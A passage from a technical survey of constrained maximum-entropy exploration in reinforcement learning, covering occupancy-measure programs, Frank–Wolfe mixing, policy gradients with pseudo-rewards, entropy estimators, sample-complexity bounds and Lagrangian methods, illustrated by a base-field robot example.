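The single-sum formula of Neu and colleagues, used earlier for the robot without a cap, provides a check. With a price on field time, the function to minimize becomes

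$$\ln\big(1+e^{v}+2e^{-v-\eta}\big)+0.3\,\eta,$$

where $v$ is the value of the field relative to the base. The minimum is at $e^v=3/4$ and $e^\eta=32/9$, and it equals $\ln 2.5+0.381\approx1.297$, the same entropy as before. Any other $v$ and any other non-negative price give an upper bound on the entropy the robot can reach. Even the crude guess $v=0$, $\eta=1$ proves that no permitted policy exceeds 1.307.

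### A wrong model breaks the limit

The flow equations contain the transition probabilities, which an exploring agent usually doesn't know. Suppose the robot plans as if every attempt to return from the field succeeds, when only nine in ten do. It solves the program above and goes to the field with probability $q = 3/7$. It then spends a fraction $q/(q+0.9)\approx0.323$ of its time there, which is over the cap.

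The usual remedy is to plan for a stricter limit than the real one. If the robot plans for a cap of 0.278, it goes to the field with probability 0.385 and actually spends just under 0.3 of its time there. Under the robot's model, the stricter cap lowers entropy by about 0.03, roughly the multiplier times the tightening of 0.022. Tightening therefore loses little entropy when the multiplier is small and the model is nearly right.

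Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2022), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, turn this idea into a learning algorithm. The agent counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state. From these counts it estimates the transition probabilities, each with a confidence range that narrows with more data. It solves the convex program with a tightened limit, follows the resulting policy, updates its counts and solves again. The tightening shrinks as the model improves.

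One version of the algorithm plans optimistically, using the most favourable model within the confidence range. Optimism encourages an agent to try what it knows little about, but it also makes violations more likely. If the robot's data allowed any return probability between 0.85 and 1, an optimistic robot would plan with 1, since that permits the highest entropy under the cap. The tightening has to be large enough to cover this error. Another version draws a plausible model at random, which takes much less computation but has a looser guarantee.

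For the optimistic version, Agarwal and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps the shortfall from the best objective is, with high probability, of order $1/\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors. An agent needs about 100 times as many steps to reduce the shortfall tenfold. Despite the "zero" in the paper's title, the agent can break the limits early on, while its model is poor. The bound on its average violation falls as $1/T$, so the total violation stays bounded however long the agent runs, but it need not be zero.

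### Sampling without a model

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that does not estimate transition probabilities. It assumes a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the algorithm chooses. The algorithm keeps a table of its current estimate of $\lambda$, along with a Lagrange multiplier for each limit and each state. The state multipliers enforce the flow equations, just as the others enforce the limits.

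In each round, the algorithm picks a state-action pair, mostly in proportion to the current guess of the visit frequencies but sometimes uniformly at random, and samples a next state from the simulator. It raises the Lagrange multiplier on any limit that the guess doesn't meet by a margin of at least $\kappa$, and lowers the multiplier where the margin is larger than $\kappa$. It also adjusts each state's multiplier to correct imbalances between arrivals and departures. Finally, it scales each entry of the guess by a factor that depends on how worthwhile the entry appears under the current multipliers, then normalizes the table so that it sums to one. After the last round, it averages all the guesses and converts the average into a policy.

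This last step needs its own proof because the average satisfies the flow equations only approximately, so its policy will not produce quite the same shares. If the flow errors add up to $e$, the policy's actual shares differ from the table's by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$ in total, because an error at one step carries over to later steps, multiplied by $\gamma$ each time. Bai and colleagues choose $\kappa$ so that the average table meets every limit with a margin, and run enough rounds to keep the flow errors too small to use up that margin, so the policy meets the original limits.

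The algorithm meets the limits in expectation over its runs, so one run may return a policy that exceeds a limit if other runs return policies that stay well below it. Since the algorithm learns in a simulator, the result applies to the final policy, not to a robot's behavior during learning.

For accuracy $\varepsilon$, the number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The best earlier method with zero violation, Triple-Q, handles only linear objectives and has a bound that grows as $1/\varepsilon^5$. At an accuracy of 0.01, this factor alone is $10^{10}$ for Triple-Q and $10^4$ for the new algorithm. The comparison flatters the new algorithm somewhat, as Triple-Q doesn't need a simulator. For linear objectives, the full bound is of order

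$$\frac{|S||A|}{\varphi^2(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\varphi$ is the margin by which some policy can meet every limit. According to the comparison in the paper, no algorithm with zero violation can improve on this by more than a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, again ignoring logarithms.

The sample bound is worse for entropy. Its proof requires an objective with a limited slope, which entropy lacks. Bai and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to each share before taking the entropy. Wolf and colleagues use a similar fix, $-\sum\lambda\ln(\lambda+\sigma)$, which differs from the true entropy by at most $\sigma$ per state-action pair. Even with these fixes, the slope can be steep in many directions at once. The bound contains the square of the overall slope, which can grow in proportion to the number of pairs, so the bound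 can grow with the square of $|S||A|$.

Bai and colleagues tested the algorithm on a random MDP with 100 states, a 15-by-15 grid and a small queue, with 100 runs of each. Only the queue, which had six states and at most 16 actions, had an entropy term in its objective. The queue's constraint values settled slightly outside the limit without tightening, which brought them within it while barely reducing the objective. These results support the theory, but only on problems small enough that a designer who knew the transition probabilities could have solved the program directly.

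### How much room the limits must leave

Tightening the limits works only if some policy can still meet them. Slater's condition, a standard assumption in convex optimization, requires some policy to meet every original limit with room to spare. Agarwal and colleagues use a strong form of it, in which that room must be large enough for the tightening. Wolf and colleagues write that the 2023 method relaxes this to the classical condition, but Bai and colleagues describe their own assumption as stronger than Slater's. Their assumption specifies a margin $\varphi$, which the algorithm uses to set $\kappa$ and its step sizes, so the designer needs to know its value.

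Always waiting keeps the capped robot 0.3 below its cap, so the margin is large. In Haviv's example, the lowest achievable share of bad time equals the limit of 0.125, so the margin is zero and neither guarantee applies. The same is true of an imitation limit with zero tolerance. With a positive tolerance, there is a margin because the reference policy satisfies the limit strictly. In the bound above, halving the margin $\varphi$ quadruples the number of samples.

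### Fixed data and changing objectives

More recent work has extended the approach, but usually without combining all the parts of constrained maximum-entropy exploration. *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Marin Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues, 2025) proves near-optimal learning rates for convex objectives when the agent starts with no knowledge of the transitions, but it does not include safety or resource limits.

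*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) handles constraints, but its objective is linear. "Offline" means that the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything new. Visit frequencies computed from such data may not satisfy the flow equations, so there may be no policy that produces them. Dividing each state-action frequency by its state's total still gives a policy, but that policy's actual visit frequencies may differ from the computed ones. Wolf and colleagues also cite a 2024 primal-dual method by Zhang and colleagues that handles convex objectives and convex constraints offline.

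Maximum entropy is a difficult objective for offline learning because it favours pairs that are rare in the data. Suppose the recordings contain only ten visits to the field, and the robot returned at the first attempt each time. A field with a true return probability of 0.9 would produce this record about 35% of the time. The robot would estimate that returning always works, plan to spend 30% of its time in the field and exceed the cap. To be safe, an offline method has to tighten the limit most where data are scarcest, which is also where exploration could increase the objective most.

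### One unknown for every state and action

The table for $\lambda$ has an entry for each state-action pair, and the program has a flow equation for each state. The 15-by-15 grid with four actions is easy, with 900 unknowns. But with ten levels per joint angle, a four-legged robot with 12 joints has $10^{12}$ postures, before counting velocities or actions. Ying and colleagues leave the occupancy space for this reason, since they expect methods there to converge extremely slowly on large problems. The algorithm of Bai and colleagues never estimates a transition probability, but it has the same difficulty because it stores and updates $\lambda$ itself.

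Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has far fewer parameters. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) does this for transitions with a low-rank structure, in which a small number of learned features determines where each action leads. Its objective is an ordinary expected reward, and its guarantees cover violations accumulated over many episodes, not the safety of each one. The paper also warns that "hard" violation can grow in proportion to the number of episodes even when "soft" violation, which lets good episodes offset bad ones, is zero. If the robot alternates between always waiting and always going, its hard violation of the 0.3 cap grows by 0.2 every second episode.

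In continuous spaces, visit frequencies can't be listed in a finite table. Wolf and colleagues fit a probability density to the places the current policy visits, using maximum likelihood, which chooses the density that makes the observed visits most probable. Because this density describes one policy's behaviour, the solver adjusts the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, rather than moving the density freely around the polytope. Every setting of the weights gives a real policy, so the flow equations hold automatically, but the entropy and the limits are generally not convex in the weights.

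## How can a policy improve when its reward depends on its own behaviour?

A reward frozen at one policy's visit frequencies can't single out the best policy, but it does show in which direction the entropy rises. Methods that maximize entropy therefore recompute the reward as the policy changes. The reward they use is the pseudo-reward, the gradient of the entropy with respect to the occupancy measure:

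$$r(s,a)=\frac{\partial H}{\partial\lambda(s,a)}=-\ln\lambda(s,a)-1.$$

Every policy's shares add up to one, so the $-1$ changes every policy's average reward by the same amount and doesn't affect which is best. The numbers below don't include it.

### Solve, mix and repeat

Hazan and colleagues proposed a simple loop based on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method from 1956 for maximizing a concave function over a convex region. They describe it for the entropy over states, but it works equally well for state-action pairs. Each round has four steps:

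1. Estimate the occupancy measure of the current mixture of policies.
2. Compute the pseudo-reward at that measure and freeze it.
3. Let an ordinary solver find the best policy for the frozen reward.
4. Add this policy to the mixture with a small weight $\eta$, and scale down the older weights to make room.

To follow a mixture, the agent draws one policy at the start of a run and uses it until the end. The mixture's occupancy measure is then the weighted average of its policies' measures, so each round moves it in a straight line through the polytope.

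The table shows the results of running the loop on the base-field robot, starting from $q=1/2$ and giving all policies so far equal weight. We assume that a robot that goes to the field uses both field actions equally often.

| Round | Average reward, always waiting | Average reward, always going | Best response | Waiting share in new mixture | Entropy of new mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0.333 | 1.330 |
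| 1 | 1.099 | 1.445 | Go | 0.167 | 1.317 |
| 2 | 1.792 | 1.222 | Wait | 0.444 | 1.265 |
| 3 | 0.811 | 1.628 | Go | 0.333 | 1.330 |
| 4 | 1.099 | 1.445 | Go | 0.267 | 1.342 |

The best responses keep switching between always going and always waiting, which have entropies of 1.040 and 0. Only the mixture approaches the optimum, where waiting has a share of 0.261. The entropy falls in the first two rounds because the new policies have weights of 1/2 and 1/3, which move the mixture past the optimum. With a constant weight of 0.1, the entropy would rise to 1.339 and then 1.342 in those rounds, and afterwards stay slightly below the maximum.

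Adamczyk and Kamoski saw similar oscillations in grid worlds when they repeatedly reset the reward to $-\ln\lambda$. To make these baseline methods converge, they had to blend each new reward with the previous one and start each solver from the last solution.

The loop's convergence proof is short. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap between the mixture's entropy and the best possible entropy after $t$ rounds. Because entropy is concave, the best occupancy measure earns at least $\delta_t$ more than the mixture under the frozen reward, and the solver's response earns at least as much as the best measure. Moving a fraction $\eta$ towards the response therefore gains at least $\eta\delta_t$, minus a loss because the true reward changes along the way:

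$$\delta_{t+1}\le(1-\eta)\,\delta_t+\beta\eta^2.$$

The constant $\beta$ measures how fast the pseudo-reward can change with the shares. The gap shrinks until it is about $\beta\eta$, so a smaller $\eta$ makes the final gap smaller but needs more rounds. Errors in the solver and in the estimated occupancy measure add to the final gap.

Entropy has an infinite $\beta$ because the logarithm becomes infinitely steep near zero, so Hazan and colleagues smooth the entropy. With 100 states and a target gap of 0.1, their guarantee requires about 25 million calls to the solver in the worst case, but the robot came close to the optimum in four rounds.

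Mixtures are also awkward to use because the agent has to store every policy it has added, and a robot that draws "always wait" spends that whole run at the base. In a small problem, the designer can convert the mixture into a single policy by dividing each share by its state's total. After four rounds, this gives the robot $q=11/19\approx0.579$, close to the best value of 0.586. With neural networks, the designer can't do this because there is no table of shares.

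### The loop as a two-player game

Zahavy and colleagues interpret the loop as a game between a player who sets costs and a player who chooses policies. Let $f=-H$, so that the goal is to minimize a convex function. Such a function is the upper envelope of its tangent planes, which means that

$$f(\lambda)=\max_z\Big[\sum_{s,a}z(s,a)\,\lambda(s,a)-f^*(z)\Big],$$

where $z$ is a table of costs and $f^*$, the Fenchel conjugate of $f$, sets the height of each plane. The cost player chooses $z$ to make this expression large, and the policy player chooses a policy to make it small. For any fixed $z$, the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $-z$.

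The players can improve their moves over repeated rounds. A player's regret is how much worse it has done than the best single move in hindsight. Zahavy and colleagues show that the average occupancy measure misses the optimum by at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. This sum typically falls as $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds, but the guarantee still covers only the average of the policies. If the cost player always chooses the best costs for the history so far, $z$ equals the gradient of $f$ at the average of the earlier measures, and the game becomes the loop of Hazan and colleagues. Other choices for the two players lead to known algorithms for imitation and for constrained MDPs.

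Tiapkin and colleagues use a different game that suits entropy better. A forecaster predicts which state-action pairs an explorer will visit, and the explorer earns more for visits the forecaster thought unlikely:

$$\max_\lambda H(\lambda)=\max_\lambda\min_p\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\ln\frac{1}{p(s,a)}.$$

For any $\lambda$, the best forecast is $p=\lambda$, which makes the sum equal to $H(\lambda)$. The explorer therefore does best by being as hard to predict as possible.

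In the EntGame algorithm, the forecaster counts past visits, adds one imaginary visit to every state-action pair, and predicts each pair's probability $p$ in proportion to these counts. The explorer plans with the reward $\ln(1/p)$ plus a bonus for actions whose results are still uncertain. It then runs a single episode, and the forecaster updates its counts. The imaginary visits keep every reward finite, and their influence fades as the real counts grow. EntGame uses much less data per round than the two earlier methods because its forecaster only has to track the average over all rounds, while those methods need an accurate estimate of each new policy's visits.

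### Taking a small step instead

A designer who wants one usable policy can adjust its parameters directly. Let $\theta$ be those parameters and $\lambda_\theta$ the occupancy measure they produce. With a fixed reward table $r$, the expected return is $J(\theta;r)=\sum r(s,a)\,\lambda_\theta(s,a)$, so its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta;r)=\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\lambda_\theta(s,a).$$

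For any smooth function $F$ of the occupancy measure, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta F(\lambda_\theta)=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\partial F}{\partial\lambda(s,a)}\,\nabla_\theta\lambda_\theta(s,a).$$

The two formulas are the same if $r(s,a)=\partial F/\partial\lambda(s,a)$, so the gradient of $F$ is an ordinary policy gradient with this pseudo-reward held fixed during differentiation.

Treating the reward as fixed still gives the correct gradient of $-\sum\lambda\ln\lambda$, even though the reward changes with the policy. By the product rule, the changing reward contributes $-\sum\lambda\,\nabla\ln\lambda=-\sum\nabla\lambda$, which is zero because the shares always add up to one.

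The robot example confirms this. At $q=1/2$ the frozen rewards are $\ln3$ at the base and $\ln6$ in the field, so a robot that goes with probability $q'$ earns $(\ln3+q'\ln6)/(1+q')$ per step. The slope of this expression at $q'=1/2$ is 0.308, the same as the slope of the entropy. With a step size of 0.25, the robot moves to $q=0.577$, then recomputes the rewards and moves to 0.584. A solver given the same first reward table jumped to $q=1$.

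An agent can estimate the gradient from runs of the current policy with the standard formula,

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta;r)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[G_0\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_0|s_0)+G_1\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_1|s_1)+\dots\big],$$

where $G_k=\gamma^k r(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^{k+1}r(s_{k+1},a_{k+1})+\dots$ is the discounted reward from step $k$ onwards. The formula makes an action more likely if rarely visited places tend to follow it. Wolf and colleagues use the same batch of runs to estimate both the occupancy measure and the gradient. Reusing the batch saves data but introduces some bias, since the estimated rewards then depend on the same chance events as the gradient.

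Researchers were slow to adopt the direct formula. In *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020) wrote down the chain rule but judged it impractical, because estimates of a distribution over a large space converge slowly. They instead estimated the gradient by solving a game based on the Fenchel conjugate, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ sampled episodes. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) returned to a direct gradient, and recent methods mostly use one too.

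### Hidden convexity

Gradient steps can get stuck if the objective has poor local optima. Entropy is concave in the occupancy measure, but Hazan and colleagues use a six-state example to prove that it isn't concave in the policy.

Averaging the action probabilities of two policies can produce a policy that visits states less evenly than either. Suppose an agent goes left or right in a small tree, then chooses between leaves 1 and 2 if it went left, or between leaves 2 and 3 if it went right. One policy goes left a third of the time and then always picks leaf 1. If it goes right, it picks leaves 2 and 3 equally often. A second policy is its mirror image. Both reach every leaf a third of the time, so the entropy over leaves is $\ln3\approx1.099$. If the agent averages the two policies' action probabilities, it reaches the leaves with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, and the entropy drops to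 1.082.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless prove that gradient ascent can reach the global optimum, using what they call hidden convexity. Suppose the current policy's entropy is $\delta$ below the maximum, and let $\lambda^*$ be the best occupancy measure. Consider the measure a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way there,

$$\lambda_\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon)\,\lambda_\theta+\varepsilon\lambda^*.$$

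It lies in the polytope, so some policy produces it, and by concavity it closes at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the gap. If that policy's parameters are within $C\varepsilon$ of $\theta$, the entropy rises by at least $\delta/C$ per unit of distance in some direction. The gradient therefore can't be zero unless $\delta$ is zero. For the robot at $q=1/2$, a tenth of the way to the best measure corresponds to $q\approx0.508$, which is a small change of policy.

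The argument also gives a rate. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a suitable gradient step achieves

$$\delta_{t+1}\le(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta_t+LC^2\varepsilon^2$$

for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. This has the same form as the inequality for the mixing loop, but now it applies to a single policy. Choosing the best $\varepsilon$ in each round makes the gap fall as $1/t$. Zhang and colleagues prove this rate when the policy is a full table of action probabilities, and an exponential rate when the objective is strongly concave.

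The result depends on being able to turn a small step in $\lambda$ into a small step in $\theta$. *On the Convergence and Sample Efficiency of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Method* (2021) notes that $\lambda$ and $\theta$ do not correspond one-to-one even for the simplest softmax policy, which gives each action a score and chooses it with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. Adding 5 to all the scores in a state changes the parameters but not the policy. The paper instead assumes that the parameters can represent every policy and that every nearby occupancy measure has a nearby parameter setting that produces it.

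Wolf and colleagues restore the correspondence by fixing one action's score in each state at zero and keeping the others between $-R$ and $R$. They also require every state to have a positive chance of being the starting state. Otherwise a policy might almost never visit some state, and a tiny change in that state's shares could mean a large change in the actions there. The limit $R$ rules out fully deterministic policies, but it still allows policies that are nearly deterministic. With two actions, one scored at zero, a score of 6.9 for the other is enough to choose it 99.9% of the time.

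Without such a limit, gradient ascent can nearly stop far from the optimum. If a robot with a softmax policy goes with probability $q=0.001$, its entropy rises by only about 0.014 per unit of score, compared with 0.077 at $q=1/2$. The slope tends to zero as the robot approaches always waiting, which is the worst policy.

Neural networks are rarely proven to meet these conditions. *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves a global guarantee for approximated occupancy measures, but assumes the approximation is uniformly good for all policies encountered during training. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) treats the problem as one of a wider class in which an algorithm can only indirectly influence the variable in which the problem is convex. In exploration, that variable is $\lambda$, which the agent can influence only by changing its policy.

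### Measuring how rare a visit is

All these methods need $\lambda$, at least at the states the agent visits. When there are few states, the agent can estimate $\lambda$ by counting visits, weighting each visit at step $t$ by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ and averaging over runs. Cutting runs off after 50 steps loses only 0.5% of the total weight when $\gamma=0.9$.

Visit counts underestimate a policy's entropy when data are limited. An agent that spreads its visits evenly over 1,000 state-action pairs has an entropy of 6.9, but the entropy calculated from 100 recorded visits is at most $\ln100\approx4.6$. *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) gives bounds on how quickly the entropy of recorded visits approaches the true value, and uses several agents in parallel to cover more states.

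Counting fails in continuous spaces, where the agent almost never visits exactly the same point twice. Nearest-neighbour estimators use distances instead. If $\rho_i$ is the distance from the $i$th visited point to its $k$th nearest neighbour, the entropy of $N$ points in $d$ dimensions is approximately

$$\frac dN\sum_{i=1}^N\ln\rho_i+\text{constant}.$$

Points in crowded regions have close neighbours, so they add little to the entropy estimate. Doubling all the distances raises the estimate by $d\ln2$. MEPOL, the unconstrained method in Yang and Spaan's safety tests, uses this kind of nearest-neighbour estimator.

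The result depends on the units, since a robot's position in millimetres would outweigh its joint angles in radians. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) therefore rescales every observation to a common mean and spread before applying the MEPOL estimator with $k=4$ to 50,500 states per training run. The paper's method aims for more varied actions, but by this measure its state coverage was not consistently better than soft actor-critic's.

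A fitted density model, like the one Wolf and colleagues use in continuous tasks, can carry over what it learned from one policy to the next. But it may assign the wrong density to states with little data, which is where the pseudo-reward is largest.

Smoothing limits such errors. For the smoothed entropy $-\sum\lambda\ln(\lambda+\sigma)$, which Hazan and colleagues also use, the pseudo-reward is

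$$-\ln(\lambda+\sigma)-\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma}.$$

Smoothing the entropy with a constant $\sigma$ gives a state-action pair the agent never visits a reward of $-\ln\sigma$ instead of infinity. The constant $\beta$ in the convergence proof becomes $2/\sigma$. With 100 states and a target gap of 0.1, the proof sets $\sigma$ to 0.00005. The smoothed entropy then differs from the true entropy by at most 0.005, but $\beta$ is 40,000, which is why the proof requires millions of rounds.

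A larger $\sigma$ speeds up learning but shrinks the reward differences between rarely visited pairs. Without smoothing, a pair with a share of 0.0001 earns 0.69 more reward than one with a share of 0.0002. With $\sigma=0.01$, it earns only 0.02 more.

### Rewarding variety in the future

Most of these estimators need fresh runs whenever the policy changes, because old runs show where an old policy went. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2026), in *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures*, avoid much of this cost by changing the objective. For each pair $(s,a)$ they consider the discounted distribution of later visits,

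$$\nu(\cdot|s,a)=(1-\gamma)\big[p_1+\gamma p_2+\gamma^2p_3+\dots\big],$$

where $p_k$ is the distribution over state-action pairs $k$ steps after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent's reward for $(s,a)$ is the entropy of $\nu(\cdot|s,a)$, apart from a constant. It thus earns more for actions that lead to a varied future. A designer can also apply the method to chosen features, such as the agent's position, instead of full state-action pairs.

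Bolland and colleagues relate this reward to occupancy entropy by proving that

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\lambda}\big[H(\nu(\cdot|s,a))\big]\le H(\lambda)+c\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\lambda\,\|\,\tilde\lambda)},$$

where $\tilde\lambda$ is the average of all the future distributions and $c$ is a finite constant. If $\tilde\lambda=\lambda$, the last term disappears. The bound then follows from concavity, since the average of several entropies can't exceed the entropy of the average. This happens when runs start from the policy's long-run distribution, and approximately when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Otherwise the new objective can exceed the occupancy entropy, so it isn't always a strict lower bound.

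For a robot that always goes and uses both field actions equally, the occupancy entropy is 1.040. If its starts follow the long-run distribution, the average future entropy is 0.983 with $\gamma=0.5$ and 1.038 with $\gamma=0.9$. The bound is much looser for an agent that commits to one half of a building at the start of each run. Its future covers only that half, so the new objective is about $\ln2$ below the occupancy entropy. The new objective therefore favours variety within each run.

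The future distribution obeys a recursion:

$$\nu(\cdot|s,a)=\mathbb E_{s',a'}\big[(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf 1_{(s',a')}+\gamma\,\nu(\cdot|s',a')\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1_{(s',a')}$ puts all its weight on the next pair. This is a Bellman equation whose unknown is a distribution instead of a number. Bolland and colleagues prove that each application shrinks the error by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so repeated application converges to the right answer for any fixed policy. The agent can also learn from old data. A recorded move from $s$ to $s'$ says nothing about which policy made it, so the agent only has to draw the next action $a'$ from its current policy.

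They added the new reward to soft actor-critic and tested it in Minigrid, a set of mazes in which the agent has to reach a goal. They compared it with plain soft actor-critic and a version that rewarded the entropy of positions over all runs. In mazes that were hard to explore, plain soft actor-critic covered the space poorly. The all-runs method eventually had the highest coverage across runs, but the new method came close and learned much faster. The new method also usually had the best coverage within single runs, though the all-runs method often caught up by the end. In mazes with random starting positions, all three covered the space about equally well across runs. Better coverage did not lead to significantly better scores at reaching the goal once the settings were well chosen.

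### How much of the Bellman equation comes back?

The recursion lets an agent evaluate its current policy in the usual way and reuse old data. Improving the policy is harder because the reward still depends on the policy. The part of the gradient that comes from the changing reward cancels for occupancy entropy but generally not for future entropy, so treating the reward as fixed when using future entropy generally gives an incorrect gradient.

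The robot can get stuck for this reason. Suppose it always goes and $\gamma=0.9$. The frozen reward is then 1.057 for going and 1.020 for waiting or for either field action. Waiting earns no extra reward for being new, because the reward depends only on what follows an action. An ordinary solver would therefore keep the policy of always going, with an average future entropy of 1.038, although $q=0.586$ would give about 1.340. The occupancy pseudo-reward avoids this problem, since the reward for waiting becomes infinite if the robot never waits.

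A bonus for action entropy would also free the robot. Bolland and colleagues found that keeping such a bonus appeared critical to stable training. Learning also became unstable when $\gamma$ was very close to 1, which makes the full benefit of the tighter bound hard to get.

EVE, the algorithm of Adamczyk and Kamoski, goes further and puts the best policy itself into one recursive equation. In its simplest form, each state-action pair has a number $Q$ that satisfies

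$$Q(s,a)=\tfrac12\ln\mathbb E\big[e^{Q(\text{next pair})}\big]-\tfrac12\ln\sum_{\text{previous pairs}}P\,e^{-Q(\text{previous pair})},$$

where $P$ is the probability of moving from the previous pair to $(s,a)$ under a reference policy. The equation looks backwards as well as forwards, because how often the agent visits a place depends on how it gets there. Its solution includes a penalty for departing from the reference policy. EVE removes the penalty by making the solution the new reference and solving again until the two agree.

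Of these methods, this one comes closest to a Bellman equation for the best policy. But it applies only to deterministic transitions and requires knowing which pairs can lead to each state. In the experiments, the algorithm had the full transition table.

### How many episodes does it take?

Tiapkin and colleagues compare bounds on the number of episodes an agent needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum entropy. They sum entropy over the steps of an episode. In the table, $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the length of an episode. The last column applies the bounds to Double Chain, the paper's own test problem, with $S=31$, $A=2$, $T=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The table omits constants and logarithms.

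| Method | Bound | Double Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing loop of Hazan and colleagues | $T^4S^2A/\varepsilon^3+S^3/\varepsilon^6$ | $3\times10^{11}$ |
| EntGame | $T^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2+TSA/\varepsilon$ | $3\times10^{10}$ |
| RegEntGame | $T^2SA/\varepsilon^2+T^8S^4A/\varepsilon$ | $5\times10^{17}$ |

RegEntGame adds action entropy to the explorer's objective and has the best bound as $\varepsilon$ tends to zero. (The bound's $T^2$ may be too optimistic, because the theorem's own number of game rounds contains $T^3$.) However, its second term is so large that, on Double Chain, the first term exceeds it only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $5\times10^{-13}$. At any practical accuracy, EntGame has the better guarantee. RegEntGame's bound matters more for theory, because it shows that, at very high accuracy, covering the environment evenly takes fewer episodes than reward-free exploration,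 which prepares an agent for every possible later reward and needs at least on the order of $T^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$.

Bounds that grow with the number of states are of little use in large environments. In *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) replace the states with a smaller number of known features that determine the transition probabilities. Their algorithm estimates the transitions and the current occupancy measure, computes the pseudo-reward, adds a bonus for uncertainty and takes a policy-gradient step.

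If the algorithm collects new episodes for every update, the number it needs to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. A second version reuses old episodes by estimating the current policy's visits one time step after another, and its bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Going from an accuracy of 0.1 to 0.01 then multiplies the bound by 100 instead of 10,000. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate matches the one Marin Moreno and colleagues proved for small tabular problems, apart from an error that depends on which policies the parameters can represent.

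For entropy, both rates assume a fixed amount of smoothing. They also apply to a policy drawn at random from all those the algorithm produced, so even this gradient method's guarantee covers a mixture, not the last policy.

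## Do Lagrangian methods yield a single policy that obeys the limits?

A Lagrangian method penalizes the agent for breaking a limit and adjusts the penalty during training. In experiments, such methods often finish with a policy that obeys the limits. For occupancy entropy, however, their guarantees cover only averages over all of training, and an average can obey a limit even when most of the individual policies break it.

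### The price of a limit

For a limit $R(\lambda)\le0$, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\lambda,\eta)=H(\lambda)-\eta\,R(\lambda),\qquad \eta\ge0,$$

where $\eta$ is the multiplier. Imagine an opponent who sees the agent's policy and then picks $\eta$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can raise $\eta$ without end and drive $L$ to minus infinity. If the policy obeys the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\eta=0$, which leaves $H(\lambda)$. An agent that plays well against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

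Lagrangian methods reverse the order by setting the Lagrange multiplier $\eta$ first and then finding the agent's best response. That response has the value $D(\eta)=\max_\lambda L(\lambda,\eta)$, which is never below the constrained optimum. By strong duality, the minimum of $D$ equals the constrained optimum.

Strong duality holds for a convex problem under Slater's condition, which requires some policy to meet the limit with a margin $\xi$, so that $R\le-\xi$. Entropy isn't concave in a policy's parameters, but Ying and colleagues prove that strong duality also holds when optimizing over those parameters. Their proof requires that the policies' occupancy measures can come arbitrarily close to every occupancy measure in the polytope. Maximizing over the parameters then gives the same value as maximizing over the polytope, where the problem is convex.

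Slater's condition also bounds the price. Let $H^*$ be the constrained optimum, $\eta^*$ the optimal multiplier and $\tilde H$ the entropy of the policy with margin $\xi$. At the price $\eta^*$, that policy scores at least $\tilde H+\eta^*\xi$, and no policy can score more than $H^*$. Therefore

$$\eta^*\le\frac{H^*-\tilde H}{\xi}.$$

For the base-field robot with a cap of 0.3 on field time, the policy of always waiting has zero entropy and a margin of 0.3. The bound on the multiplier is therefore $1.297/0.3\approx4.3$, while its true value is 1.27.

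Without a margin, there may be no finite Lagrange multiplier that enforces the limit. Suppose the robot must exactly copy a reference policy that goes to the field with probability 0.1. For small deviations from the reference, the entropy gain is proportional to the deviation, while the KL divergence grows with its square. So for any finite multiplier, a small enough deviation can add more entropy than the KL penalty subtracts.

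### Adjusting the policy and the price in turn

Since the designer doesn't know the right price in advance, the method alternates between two steps:

1. Improve the policy at the current price, using the pseudo-reward $-\ln\lambda(s,a)-\eta\,c(s,a)$ if the limit is on an expected cost $c$.
2. Update the price to $\max(0,\,\eta+\alpha R(\lambda))$, where $\alpha$ is a step size. The price rises if the policy breaks the limit and falls if the policy has room to spare.

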